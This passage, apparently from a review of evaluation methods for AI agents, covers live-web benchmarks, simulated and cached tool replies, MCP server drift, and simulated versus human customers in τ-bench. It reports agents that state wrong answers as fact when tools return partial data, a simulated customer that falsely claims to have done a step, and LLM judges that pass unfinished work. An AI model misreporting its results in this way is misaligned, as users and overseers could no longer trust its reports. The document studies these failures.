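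With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs. Its success rates differed from the human ones by only 3.8 percentage points on average, because some wrong passes and wrong failures cancelled out. The scores depended heavily on the underlying model. WebJudge scored all six agents higher than people did when it used GPT-4o, and lower when it used o4-mini. For the same Operator runs, it gave a success rate of 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini.

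Some of the disagreement with users may come from WebJudge's rules. If a task asks for products under $50 and the agent sets the filter to under $25, the run fails, which seems fair because the shopper would miss some products. But an agent can also fail for typing all the requirements into the search box, because a search doesn't guarantee that every result meets them. A shopper looking for a television would have no reason to object to this method if it found the right one.

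### Where Online-Mind2Web stands now

The 2025 scores are out of date. In *Introducing GPT-5.4*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% using only screenshots. In April 2026, Browser Use's commercial cloud agent ranked first with 97.0% on Steel's *Online-Mind2Web*, a leaderboard run by a vendor. The developers reported these scores themselves, and Steel warns that they are not directly comparable because OpenAI and Browser Use used different judges.

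When scores are this high, grading errors may affect them more than differences between agents do. A score of 97% leaves nine failures in 300 tasks, while WebJudge with o4-mini originally disagreed with people on one run in seven, or about 43 in 300. Newer judges may be better, and successful runs may be easier to grade. Independent results are older and much lower. *Browser Use* with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, scored 40.0% on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose staff have since paused adding new models.

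A nearly perfect score on this test doesn't mean agents can do almost anything on the web. The best result on ClawBench, another test on live sites, was 33.3% in July 2026, according to the same vendor's list of leaderboards.

### Blocked visits and lost runs

Xue and colleagues excluded ambiguous tasks from Online-Mind2Web, along with sites that have strong protection against bots, such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs). This makes grading fairer, but real users give vague instructions and want things from protected sites. The score therefore applies to clear requests on sites that agents can access.

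*ClawBench* (2026) asked an agent to find an apartment on the property site Zillow and submit a rental application. Zillow blocked the agent, which went to a different property site and never submitted an application. The judge failed the run. For the user, the result is the same whether the agent couldn't do the task or couldn't access the site.

If $b$ is the share of requests that involve a site that blocks the agent, then the overall success rate is

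$$S = (1-b)\,S_{\text{open}} + b\,S_{\text{blocked}}$$

If sites block a tenth of an agent's requests and it succeeds on 70% of the rest, its overall success rate is 63%. A test that excludes blocked sites would still report 70%. *WebGym* (2026), a large set of tasks for training web agents, also excludes sites that often block the agent, so an agent trained on it gets little practice in responding sensibly when a site blocks it.

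The size of $b$ varies from test to test. *Back to Basics* found that nine Online-Mind2Web sites, which accounted for 20 tasks, blocked its researchers' network. Excluding those tasks raised the agent's score only from 25.7% to 26.1%. In *WebFovea* (2026), 16 of 100 public tasks from another live benchmark were on sites that the researchers couldn't reach. In addition, 13 reference answers no longer matched the live site or used a different definition, such as measuring a gas's effect on the climate over 100 years instead of 20. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer so that evaluators can tell an agent's mistake from a change in the data.

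Websites may also block agents based on the connection the agents use. An agent in a user's own browser may reach sites that refuse visitors from a research network or a data centre. A test that includes blocked tasks would then understate the agent's success in real use.

Agents can also fail tasks because their tools don't work. In *LiveAgentBench*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 374 mostly Chinese-language tasks, many of them based on questions people had posted online. With AWorld, an open-source agent framework, 44 of the tasks (11.76%) failed to execute because of instability. In other cases, the agent planned the right steps, but a website had shut down or a tool couldn't read an audio or video file.

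AWorld solved 15.5% of the tasks, about eight points fewer than the average of the five commercial agents. Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to instability, but instability probably had a smaller effect. AWorld solved 58 of the 330 tasks that ran, or 17.6%. If it had done equally well on the 44 that did not run, its overall score would have risen by only two points. It would have had to solve about 31 of those 44 to close the gap. Unless they were unusually easy, most of the gap must have other causes, such as AWorld's older model or the tools it had.

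Li and colleagues also chose questions whose answers don't change over time. This keeps grading simple but excludes much of what people use the live web for, such as current prices and train times.

### Common rules for a changing web

Akkil and colleagues tried to standardize how evaluators handle changes to live websites. Besides the relative dates and named websites, they replaced "open now" with a fixed time in Emergence WebVoyager and recommend running the test from the United States. It has 535 tasks, about a tenth of which require deeper reasoning, many steps or time-sensitive information. Evaluators may repeat a run after a website outage but not after an agent's own mistake. Two people grade each run using written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time.

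Operator succeeded on 68.6% of these tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on its own selection from WebVoyager. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com, so an average over 15 sites would be misleading for a travel company. Individual tasks took between 29 seconds and almost 23 minutes.

Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks with harder ones and ruled out detours to other sites, so the 18-point difference doesn't measure how much OpenAI overstated Operator's ability. Several of these researchers work for Emergence AI, which develops the competing Agent-E. The new score may even be too high for some uses, because their rules let a person solve a CAPTCHA if it appears on a site that the task requires. An agent working alone overnight would do worse.

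Careful timing can also limit the effects of change. *RMSWeb* runs all the models it compares in the same period, so a site redesign is less likely to affect only some of them. *CAP* (2026), a live test with 420 tasks, writes and runs each task within about a week and avoids information that changes quickly. It also asks evaluators to report the date with the score. These precautions help to compare agents on the current web, but they can't show how well an agent will handle next year's version of a site.

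### Redesigning a website on purpose

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) studied that problem by making the changes themselves. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions, most of them modelled on different eras of web design. Some early versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, while a modern one has icons and pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and 231 goals stay the same across all six versions, which gives 1,386 tasks. On the live web, a new design often arrives with new content, so researchers can't separate the effects of the two.

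The effect of a site's design depended on the agent's input. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, read screenshots with labels on the parts of the page it could use. Its success rate ranged from 2.6% on the oldest design to 21.4% on the best one. When it read the page's code instead, the range was only 20.4% to 27.8%, probably because redesigns change a page's appearance more than its structure. People succeeded on 97.1% of tasks.

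Training on one version could make an agent worse on others. Ishmam and Marino trained the text-only model Qwen-3 4B on successful runs from the oldest version.

| Version used in the test | No extra training | Trained on version 1 | Trained on versions 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 22.0% | 23.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 19.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 16.5% | 31.7% |
| 4 | 20.7% | 15.2% | 31.3% |
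| 5 (modern) | 18.8% | 9.7% | 31.0% |
| 6 (minimal) | 23.0% | 12.9% | 29.7% |

The training raised the model's success on version 1, which it had practised on, by one point and cut its success on version 5 by almost half. A developer who tested only version 1 would have seen a slight improvement. Training on five versions improved the model's success on all six, including the one it had never seen.

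These results show that a redesign alone can change an agent's success rate, but they don't predict how far a current commercial agent's success rate would fall. Ishmam and Marino tested only open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Their site versions also span the history of the web, while a real shop usually changes one menu or checkout page at a time.

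### Can a test be realistic, repeatable and large?

Yuan and colleagues argue that existing web tests sacrifice at least one of realism, repeatability and size. Live sites are more realistic than replicas, but results on them are harder to repeat. Both kinds of test take a lot of human work, which limits their size. One benchmark with a simulated company took about 3,000 hours of work for 175 tasks.

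WebForge is an attempt to get all three by having AI agents build the test. One agent plans a task and its solution, and a second builds a small website with real images and product information. A third repairs faults and adds the pop-ups, cookie notices and delays that replicas usually lack. A fourth follows the planned solution in a browser and rejects the task if the solution fails. Of 1,260 candidate tasks, 934 passed this check. In one example, the user wants to marry at an estate on a Saturday in May 2026 when the white roses are in full bloom and the price is low. The agent being tested has to compare a colour-coded price calendar with a chart of flowering times, then book for 80 guests and report the total of $11,440.

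This largely resolves the conflict between repeatability and size. Each site is a set of files that anyone can open in a browser, and no person has to write the tasks. But the sites are not fully realistic. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no server behind them and can't reproduce live flight availability or several people editing the same document. A simulated shop has at most a few hundred products, while a real one may have millions. The added pop-ups are useful obstacles, but they are the same in every run, and nothing on the site changes after the test is built.

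The automatic check also affects which tasks stay in the benchmark. It passed 89% of information-retrieval tasks but only 64% of consumer transactions, such as purchases and bookings. The benchmark therefore ended up with 160 retrieval tasks and 115 transactions, although the pipeline had produced equal numbers. Agents averaged 56.9% on retrieval and 48.3% on transactions, so the filter made the test somewhat easier.

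Gemini 3 Pro came first on WebForge with 75.9%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 69.9%. Yuan and colleagues cite a separate 100-task browser benchmark as evidence that these results carry over. Gemini 3 Pro also beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on that benchmark, with GPT-5 behind both. But WebForge tested GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so the benchmarks share only two models, whose order would match by chance half the time. A stronger check would test more agents on generated sites and the live sites they imitate, with both tests run in the same week.

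## Recorded and simulated tools compared with real ones

The service behind an API can change, just as a web page can be redesigned. Its data changes from day to day, and its owner may rename a parameter or shut the service down. Access keys expire. An agent that makes many calls can hit a rate limit, a cap on how many calls a service accepts in a given time, and any service can go down temporarily. Test designers can avoid these problems by giving the agent recorded or simulated replies, but the score then reflects performance with tools that are more reliable than real ones.

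### When the right answer changes

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weather tool that returns "sunny" today and "cloudy" tomorrow. If the answer key says "sunny", an agent that calls the tool tomorrow and correctly reports "cloudy" fails, while an agent that guesses "sunny" without calling the tool passes.

Wang and colleagues recommend parallel testing, in which the evaluator runs a reference program at the same time as the agent and compares the two results. If the weather is now cloudy, both should report "cloudy". This works for changing data, but a renamed parameter or a closed service breaks the reference program as well. It is also awkward for actions, since a reference program that books a flight might take the last seat before the agent can book it.

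Other benchmarks compare the text of the agent's tool call with a reference answer and never execute the call. Changes in live data, such as the weather, therefore can't affect the score, but the test doesn't measure what the agent would do with the result.

### What happened to ToolBench

ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark, has more than 16,000 real APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a language model wrote a test call for each API, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded.

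*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) overstates this result by citing it as evidence that the other 55.6% of the APIs are no longer available. About a quarter of all calls failed because of errors in the benchmark's own processing of the API documentation, which Guo and colleagues later fixed. If all of those APIs still worked, the share of working APIs would be 70%. Another 15% of calls failed to connect, including timeouts and rate limits, so some might have worked an hour later. About 6% lacked authorisation, and changed parameters and missing services each accounted for less than 4%.

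Guo and colleagues also reran four agents on 200 tasks with ToolBench's original settings. Two used GPT-3.5, and two used ToolLLaMA, an open model trained on ToolBench data. For each model, one agent followed a single path and the other used a search method that backtracks and tries another path when it gets stuck.

| Agent | Pass rate reported by ToolBench | Pass rate in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
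| GPT-3.5, single path | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, search | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA, single path | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, search | 57.0% | 34.0% |

With search, ToolLLaMA went from slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 to 19 points behind. GPT-3.5's drops could be due to chance, since over three more runs its pass rate varied by 6 points with a single path and by 8.5 points with search. ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop with search is harder to attribute to chance.

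Guo and colleagues tested the effect of outages directly by disabling up to half of a set of working tools, and the agents' success rates fell considerably. However, the rerun can't show how much of ToolLLaMA's drop came from failed APIs, because the grader was also unreliable.

### A grader that passed unsolved tasks

ToolBench graded agents with an LLM judge, the language model GPT-3.5. The judge first classified each task as solvable or unsolvable. If a task was classified as unsolvable, the agent passed, whatever answer it gave.

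In one run of GPT-3.5 with a single path, the judge labeled 23 of the 200 tasks unsolvable and accepted 19 answers as solutions, for a pass rate of 33%. In a run on the same tasks with search, it labeled 68 unsolvable and accepted only 17 answers, but the pass rate rose to 50.5%.

StableToolBench fixes the list of tasks in advance. Three stronger models voted on whether each of the 1,100 test tasks was solvable, which left 765. GPT-4 Turbo then graded only the answers. GPT-3.5 still did better with search (63.0%) than with a single path (46.6%) under this grader, so the old rule did not account for all of search's advantage.

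The new judge still agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 50 answers, compared with 68% for the old one, a difference of three answers. Agreement on whether tasks were solvable rose more, from 65% to 80%.

### How the virtual server works

StableToolBench also puts a virtual server between the agent and the real APIs. Suppose an agent asks a currency service for the euro-to-yen exchange rate.

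1. The server searches its cache, a store of earlier replies, for a call to the same API with the same arguments. If it finds one, it returns the stored reply.
2. Otherwise, it calls the real service and passes on the reply if the call succeeds.
3. If the call fails, GPT-4 Turbo imitates the service, using the API's documentation and up to five real replies as examples.

The server saves any new reply in the cache, so the next agent that makes the same request gets the same exchange rate, even if GPT-4 Turbo made it up. This makes scores much more stable. GPT-4 Turbo with search succeeded on 73.2% of tasks with all the real tools available and 74.2% with half of them disabled.

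But agents don't all get the same mixture of recorded and simulated replies. The cache held about 97% of the calls made by agents whose earlier runs had helped fill it. For newer models, the figure was between 76% and 91%. An agent with an unusual approach will make more unrecorded calls, so it may depend more on the simulator.

The simulator also makes broken tools appear to work, such as a service that closed a year ago. Its instructions are to leave the error field empty and reply with practical content, even if most of the examples are error messages.

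Guo and colleagues asked three people to compare 70 real replies with simulated ones, and the three had trouble telling which were real. This shows that the simulated replies were plausible, but the researchers didn't require them to be true. In their view, a simulated weather service only needs to give a reasonable temperature. A reasonable temperature is enough to test whether an agent can call a weather service, but not whether a traveller would get the right forecast.

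### Training a model to imitate 7,000 APIs

A general-purpose model relies mainly on documentation to simulate an API, and documentation often leaves out how the service behaves in practice. To get closer to real behaviour, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of requests and replies for *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*.

They first had language models invent realistic situations in which someone would use each API and write requests to fit. They sent these requests to the real services and filtered the replies, but kept about 10,000 failures caused by wrong or missing parameters. GPT-4o added some synthetic pairs of requests and replies, bringing the total to 95,272 training examples from 7,437 APIs. For almost half of them, OpenAI's o1-preview also wrote an explanation of how the service might work internally. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the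 examples and explanations.

The fidelity of the simulated replies was measured in three ways. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a simulated reply shares with the real one. A second measure compares the meaning of the two replies using numerical representations of the texts. An LLM judge also rated, on a ten-point scale, how well each simulated reply fitted the documentation and the request.

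| Test calls | BLEU, GPT-4o | BLEU, MirrorAPI | Judge, GPT-4o | Judge, MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIs with the most training data | 10.0 | 74.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| New APIs, successful calls | 13.4 | 35.6 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| New APIs, failed calls | 10.7 | 89.9 | 2.1 | 8.3 |

GPT-4o scored poorly even with the judge, which was meant to accept any reasonable reply. MirrorAPI imitated familiar APIs well but lost much of its advantage on successful calls to new ones. On those calls, o1-preview got a higher rating from the judge (7.7) without any special training. The high scores on failed calls may be due to error messages being formulaic.

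More importantly, Guo and colleagues tested whether agents succeed equally often with real and simulated tools. They used 158 requests and three models, each with both the single-path and search methods. Success rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real tools. Plain simulation with GPT-4o gave significantly lower rates, so it underestimated the agents' performance.

The matching success rates support MirrorAPI only as a substitute for working tools, because the team had removed every request that involved an unavailable tool. MirrorAPI also doesn't imitate connection failures. The team instructed one of its two graders to assume that the information in an answer was accurate, so that grader could pass an agent that reported an invented price. Matching success rates under that grader don't show that the simulated prices were right.

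ToolLLaMA's scores show how much a result can depend on the source of the tool replies and on the grader. All of these results are for ToolLLaMA with search on the same group of tasks, except that the last three exclude tasks the voting models judged unsolvable.

| Source of the tools' replies | Grader | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real APIs, ToolBench's report | GPT-3.5 | 57.0% |
| Real APIs, later rerun | GPT-3.5 | 34.0% |
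| Cache, with GPT-4 Turbo as simulator | GPT-4 Turbo | 44.5% |
| MirrorAPI with extra training on the cache | GPT-4o | 28.4% |
| Real APIs, runs released by ToolBench | GPT-4o | 7.4% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the very low last figure to a stricter grader and to the many failed tools in those old runs. A stable benchmark makes scores comparable only within one version.

Simulation can also change which method looks best. In the original StableToolBench, search raised ToolLLaMA's average from 33.9% to 46.6%. With the trained simulator, the two methods scored 22.9% and 22.8%. Guo and colleagues think search lost its advantage because fewer tools failed, so the agent had less reason to backtrack. They had also changed the grader, so this explanation isn't certain. Still, a test without tool failures can't measure how well an agent handles them.

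### Changing tools on purpose

Researchers can also make tools change or fail in a controlled way. To build ToolQA-D, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to change the names, parameters and reply formats of the tools in an existing question-answering benchmark (*Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, 2024). The agent's prompt still described the old versions. If the agent called an outdated tool, it received an error message pointing to the new one, so it could recover by reading the message and trying again.

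| Agent | Easy questions, original tools | Easy, changed tools | Hard questions, original tools | Hard, changed tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2% | 60.2% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 56.0% | 36.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4 | 57.7% | 40.3% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the original tools | 70.2% | 20.4% | 29.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on changing tools | 66.7% | 61.6% | 30.3% | 28.3% |

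The small Llama model trained on the original tools beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5 points on easy questions. After the tools changed, it was 40 points behind because it kept relying on the outdated descriptions. Another version of the same model, trained on a different set of altered tools, lost only 5 points. A test that kept the original tools would have favoured the first model, although the second is the better choice for any company whose tools change.

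In separate tests with Llama models, changes to tool parameters reduced performance more than changes to tool names, and new reply formats reduced it least. An agent may overlook a changed parameter when the tool's name stays the same.

These models are old, and GPT-4's random changes may not resemble those developers make. Many harnesses also fetch current tool descriptions, which would remove much of the problem. But newer small models still have this weakness. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B with renamed fields, outdated examples and distracting extra tools. Adding software that repairs faulty calls raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on one benchmark and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another, so part of the loss depends on the harness.

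### Injected faults and reworded requests

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) runs tasks repeatedly and adds two kinds of disturbance. The first rewords the request without changing the correct outcome, for example by using synonyms, reordering the conditions or adding irrelevant details. The second makes some tool calls fail or return bad data. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. The database contains a $500 flight and a $300 flight, and a program checks that Bob has a confirmed seat on the cheaper one.

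Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the heaviest rewording, so the drop is probably real, at least for these tasks.

The results for different faults are much weaker evidence:

| Injected fault | Success rate | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 98.75% | 79 |
| Incomplete replies | 97.5% | 78 |
| Mixed faults | 96.25% | 77 |
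| Rate limits | 93.75% | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and suggests that a mixture of faults may help agents adapt. But the results for rate limits and the mixture differ by only two runs. The study has just 20 synthetic tasks, two older models and two runs per condition. Gupta also advises readers to expect 70–80% success in production when a benchmark reports 90%, but the study has no production data to support this.

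A larger experiment suggests that incomplete replies are more dangerous than Gupta's figures imply. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) covers 2,100 runs with injected faults, in which four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server. The agents recovered and gave a correct result in only 19–68% of runs. In 6–26%, they stated a wrong answer as fact. When tools returned only partial data, this share rose to as much as 38%, whereas agents whose requests were refused outright tended to admit failure. A monitor that checked the agents' claims against the tools' output cut these false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

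*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) also identifies faults without an error message as the hardest for agents. It cites an earlier experiment in which models often accepted wrong results from a deliberately faulty calculator. The models did better after a short warning that the tool might be unreliable.

### Does the Model Context Protocol solve the problem?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of related tools, such as one for searching for train tickets and another for looking up station codes, and describes them to the model. Mo and colleagues argue that MCP is more stable than ordinary APIs because developers can maintain servers like software packages.

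LiveMCPBench has 95 everyday tasks and 70 servers with 527 tools, packaged so that anyone can run the same versions. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 78.95% of the tasks, while most of the other models completed between 30% and 50%. The tools' code stays the same, but many tools fetch live news, weather or share prices, so the correct answers can change. An LLM judge therefore checks each agent's trajectory against a list of key points. It agreed with people on about 80% of runs by Claude models. In one case, it passed an agent that had created the required file without finding the information that belonged in it.

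The benchmark is stable partly because of the tools it includes. Mo and colleagues left out every server that needed an access key, and most did. Expired keys therefore can't affect the score, but the test also excludes many tools that companies use. Network timeouts still occurred, and an agent sometimes gave up after one instead of trying again. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address the long-term maintenance of servers.

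Later evidence contradicts the broader claim that MCP avoids instability. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked remote servers weekly for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also traced the histories of 515 servers and found that developers had modified or removed 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. A company can keep an old version of a server on its own computers, but it can't stop a remote server from changing.

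Updates can also lower scores without breaking anything. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 revise 123 servers in five rounds while preserving their original functions. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, it asked for all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. When a revised tool description included a note that another tool could look up station codes, the agent looked them up, searched between only two stations and missed other trains.

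Three models scored about the same on the original servers, but their scores differed more after five rounds of changes. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, and Claude Opus 4.6 only from 7.15 to 6.77.

Liu and colleagues then tested 50 real historical versions of the tools and interpreted the results as confirming this effect. GPT-5.4 did worse with the historical versions, scoring 6.63 compared with 7.56 for the current ones, but the older tools may have lacked features that the tasks needed. The comparison shows that the tool version affects performance, but not that real updates make agents worse.

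Some tool updates change what the same call does. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), if an agent gives only a name, version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server creates a public code repository, while version 1.4 creates a private one. An agent that passed its tests with version 1.4 could expose a company's code if the company ran version 1.3.

### Errors removed and conditions hidden

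A frozen environment prevents correct answers from going out of date and keeps agents from losing points because a service closed before they were tested. If every agent gets the same replies, it also removes differences between test days. It can't prevent grading mistakes, and a poor simulator adds errors of its own. Those errors can also distort forecasts when developers simulate tools to predict a model's behaviour before release.

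The main conditions it hides are outages, rate limits, expired keys, incomplete replies and updates. Even rare failures matter in long tasks. Suppose that each call fails with probability $f$, that the agent recovers from a failure with probability $r$, and that a task takes $n$ calls. If failures are independent and an unrecovered one ruins the task, then

$$S_{\text{real}} = S_{\text{frozen}} \times [1-f(1-r)]^n$$

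An agent that completes 80% of 20-call tasks in a frozen environment would complete about 65% of them if 2% of calls failed and it recovered from half of those failures. Real outages come in clusters, so they would probably affect fewer tasks but would cause problems for many users at once.

A company can estimate $f$ from its own logs and inject faults at that rate into an otherwise frozen test. This method would miss incomplete replies and changed defaults, because the logs record those calls as successes. To find them, the company has to compare the tools' replies and effects with what it expects, and repeat the check after each update.

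## Experiments that replace simulated users with people

Test designers simulate customers as well as tools, and an agent's score can depend on which model simulates the customer. Two research teams compared simulated customers with real people by recruiting participants to play the customer in τ-bench.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the agent (GPT-5.2), the tasks and the grader the same. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Three separate groups each worked through all 165 retail and airline tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Each participant read an instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with the agent as the customer. Participants typed a stop command when they thought the task was over, then filled in a survey. The researchers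 also ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and 77.8% of those with the most favourable simulator. This 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance over this many conversations, but it is the largest among 31 simulators, so it isn't typical. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models that other teams had trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues think these four were bad at following complicated role-playing instructions, and don't regard them as more lifelike.

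### How people and simulators write

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The person's first login failed, and when the agent asked which order it was, the person answered "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the request for a name and postcode with "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and said it had forgotten the order number. The person sent eight messages in total, and GPT-4o sent three.

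Zhou and colleagues measured such differences along four dimensions, using software that searches the customer's messages for particular words and patterns. UserLM-8B in the table is one of the models trained to imitate users.

| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
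| Information pattern | Identifiers per message, such as order numbers | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Error reaction | Messages that switch to another plan | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

The name of the fourth dimension is a little misleading, because the software counts angry phrases and changes of plan in all messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The figures show that people and simulators use different words, but not how either responds to a particular error.

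Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperative, forthcoming simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, but their experiment can't show which of the differences raises the success rate. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) provide evidence against one obvious candidate. They ran a GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family with seven simulated customers. When only the customer changed, the agent's mean success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% overall and from 58.8% to 88.6% on retail tasks.

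The simulators' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which their instructions forbid. Yet the agent's pass rate was only about 4 points lower on average when this happened, and in many combinations of simulator and business it was higher. When a simulator strayed from its goal, for instance by stopping too soon, the pass rate was 51.5 points lower. Early disclosure saved the agent about one tool call per successful conversation.

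Jain and Sandhu measured how well the simulator followed its instructions, not how closely it resembled a person, and a language model judged the results. Still, their results make it doubtful that volunteered order numbers account for most of the 14 points. They also found that the simulated customer had broken its instructions in 24.4% of the conversations the agent passed. One simulated customer said it had turned off a phone's airplane mode when it had not.

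### The User-Sim Index

To rank the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. For each behaviour $m$, they compare the simulator's figure $M_m$ with the human figure $H_m$:

$$\text{Dice}_m = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M_m, H_m)}{M_m + H_m}$$

The result is 100 if the two are equal. Averaging over the behaviours in each dimension gives four scores, $D_1$ to $D_4$.

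Another component compares the agent's success rates. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error, the average distance between the success rate with the simulator and the rate with people:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, and $N$ is the total. The last component, $\text{Eval}$, measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match those of people about the same conversations. The index is the plain average of all six:

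$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}\bigr)$$

The groups of participants score 92.7 when compared with each other, because no two groups behave identically. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0, and its weakest component is communication style, at 45.1.

An index like this can give opposite errors the same score. GPT-4o expresses uncertainty twice as often as people do and scores 66.7 on that measure. A simulator that did so half as often as people would also score 66.7, although the two simulated customers would be difficult for an agent for different reasons. The measures are also averages over many conversations, so a simulator that was excessively polite in half of them and curt in the rest could match the human average for politeness without resembling any real person.

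Combining the components into one index also hides how well a simulator does on each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but its index is only 60.3 because it doesn't write like them. GPT-5.1 has a higher index, 73.5, but a calibration error of 0.172. A developer who wanted a realistic success rate and chose the simulator with the higher index would get about twice the calibration error.

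A different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), tested measures of this kind in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by deliberately making simulators worse. In one condition, they told every simulated user to approve work with errors or missing features. A behavioural index from the 451-person study gave the unaltered group the higher score in only 55% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

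The team's measures of group behaviour had a similar weakness. Their normal simulator wrote more messages than real users do, so cutting its conversations short made the simulated users look more human as a group, even though they now left before checking the work. Comparing each conversation with the requirements of the specific user it imitated detected this problem, but only slightly more often than chance.

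### When the customer and the grader disagree

The success rates so far come from τ-bench's own grader, a program that checks the final database and the agent's messages. Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants judged 70.6% of the interactions that the program failed (reward 0) successful. The program also erred in the other direction, at least from the customer's point of view, since participants judged 33% of the interactions it passed (reward 1) unsuccessful or only partly successful. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers of conversations.

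| | Participant saw a success | Participant saw a failure or partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 211 | 104 |
| Reward 0 | 127 | 53 |

In 231 of the 495 conversations (47%), the participants and the grader disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded. The grader judged 63.6% of the conversations successful and the participants about 68%. These rates were close because disagreements in one direction nearly cancelled out those in the other. Someone who compared only the rates would think the grader was a good substitute for asking customers.

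Either the participant or the grader can be wrong about whether the agent succeeded. Participants couldn't see the database, so some may have been satisfied even though the agent had refunded the wrong card. Others may have caused the agent's score of zero themselves. In the τ-bench task about Mei Davis, who can either return a bottle or exchange two other items, the agent passes only if its messages contain both possible savings. A participant who forgot to ask about the second could be satisfied with a conversation that the grader failed.

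Correct refusals cause the opposite disagreement. If the airline's rules forbid a change and the agent explains this, the database ends up as it should and the reward is 1, but the customer still doesn't have her new flight. The survey included the answer "no" because of a policy that the agent clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations with that answer had a reward of 1. Some of the 33% may be refusals of this kind. An airline would count them as good work, so it would have to separate them from bookings that the agent left half finished.

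A language model's survey answers can't replace the participants' answers. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the participants did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. It rated task success slightly lower than they did.

### Tasks that people make easier or harder

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) began by testing how much the choice of simulator matters. Their GPT-4o agent attempted the 115 retail tasks with each of four models as the customer. It succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They ran each simulator only three times, with a standard deviation of more than 3 points for these two, so the difference of nearly 9 points is probably real but its size is uncertain.

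They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria talk to the same agent. They had first run the retail test five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They took three tasks from each level, 18 in all, which fixed the simulated success rate at 50%. Each participant attempted four of these tasks.

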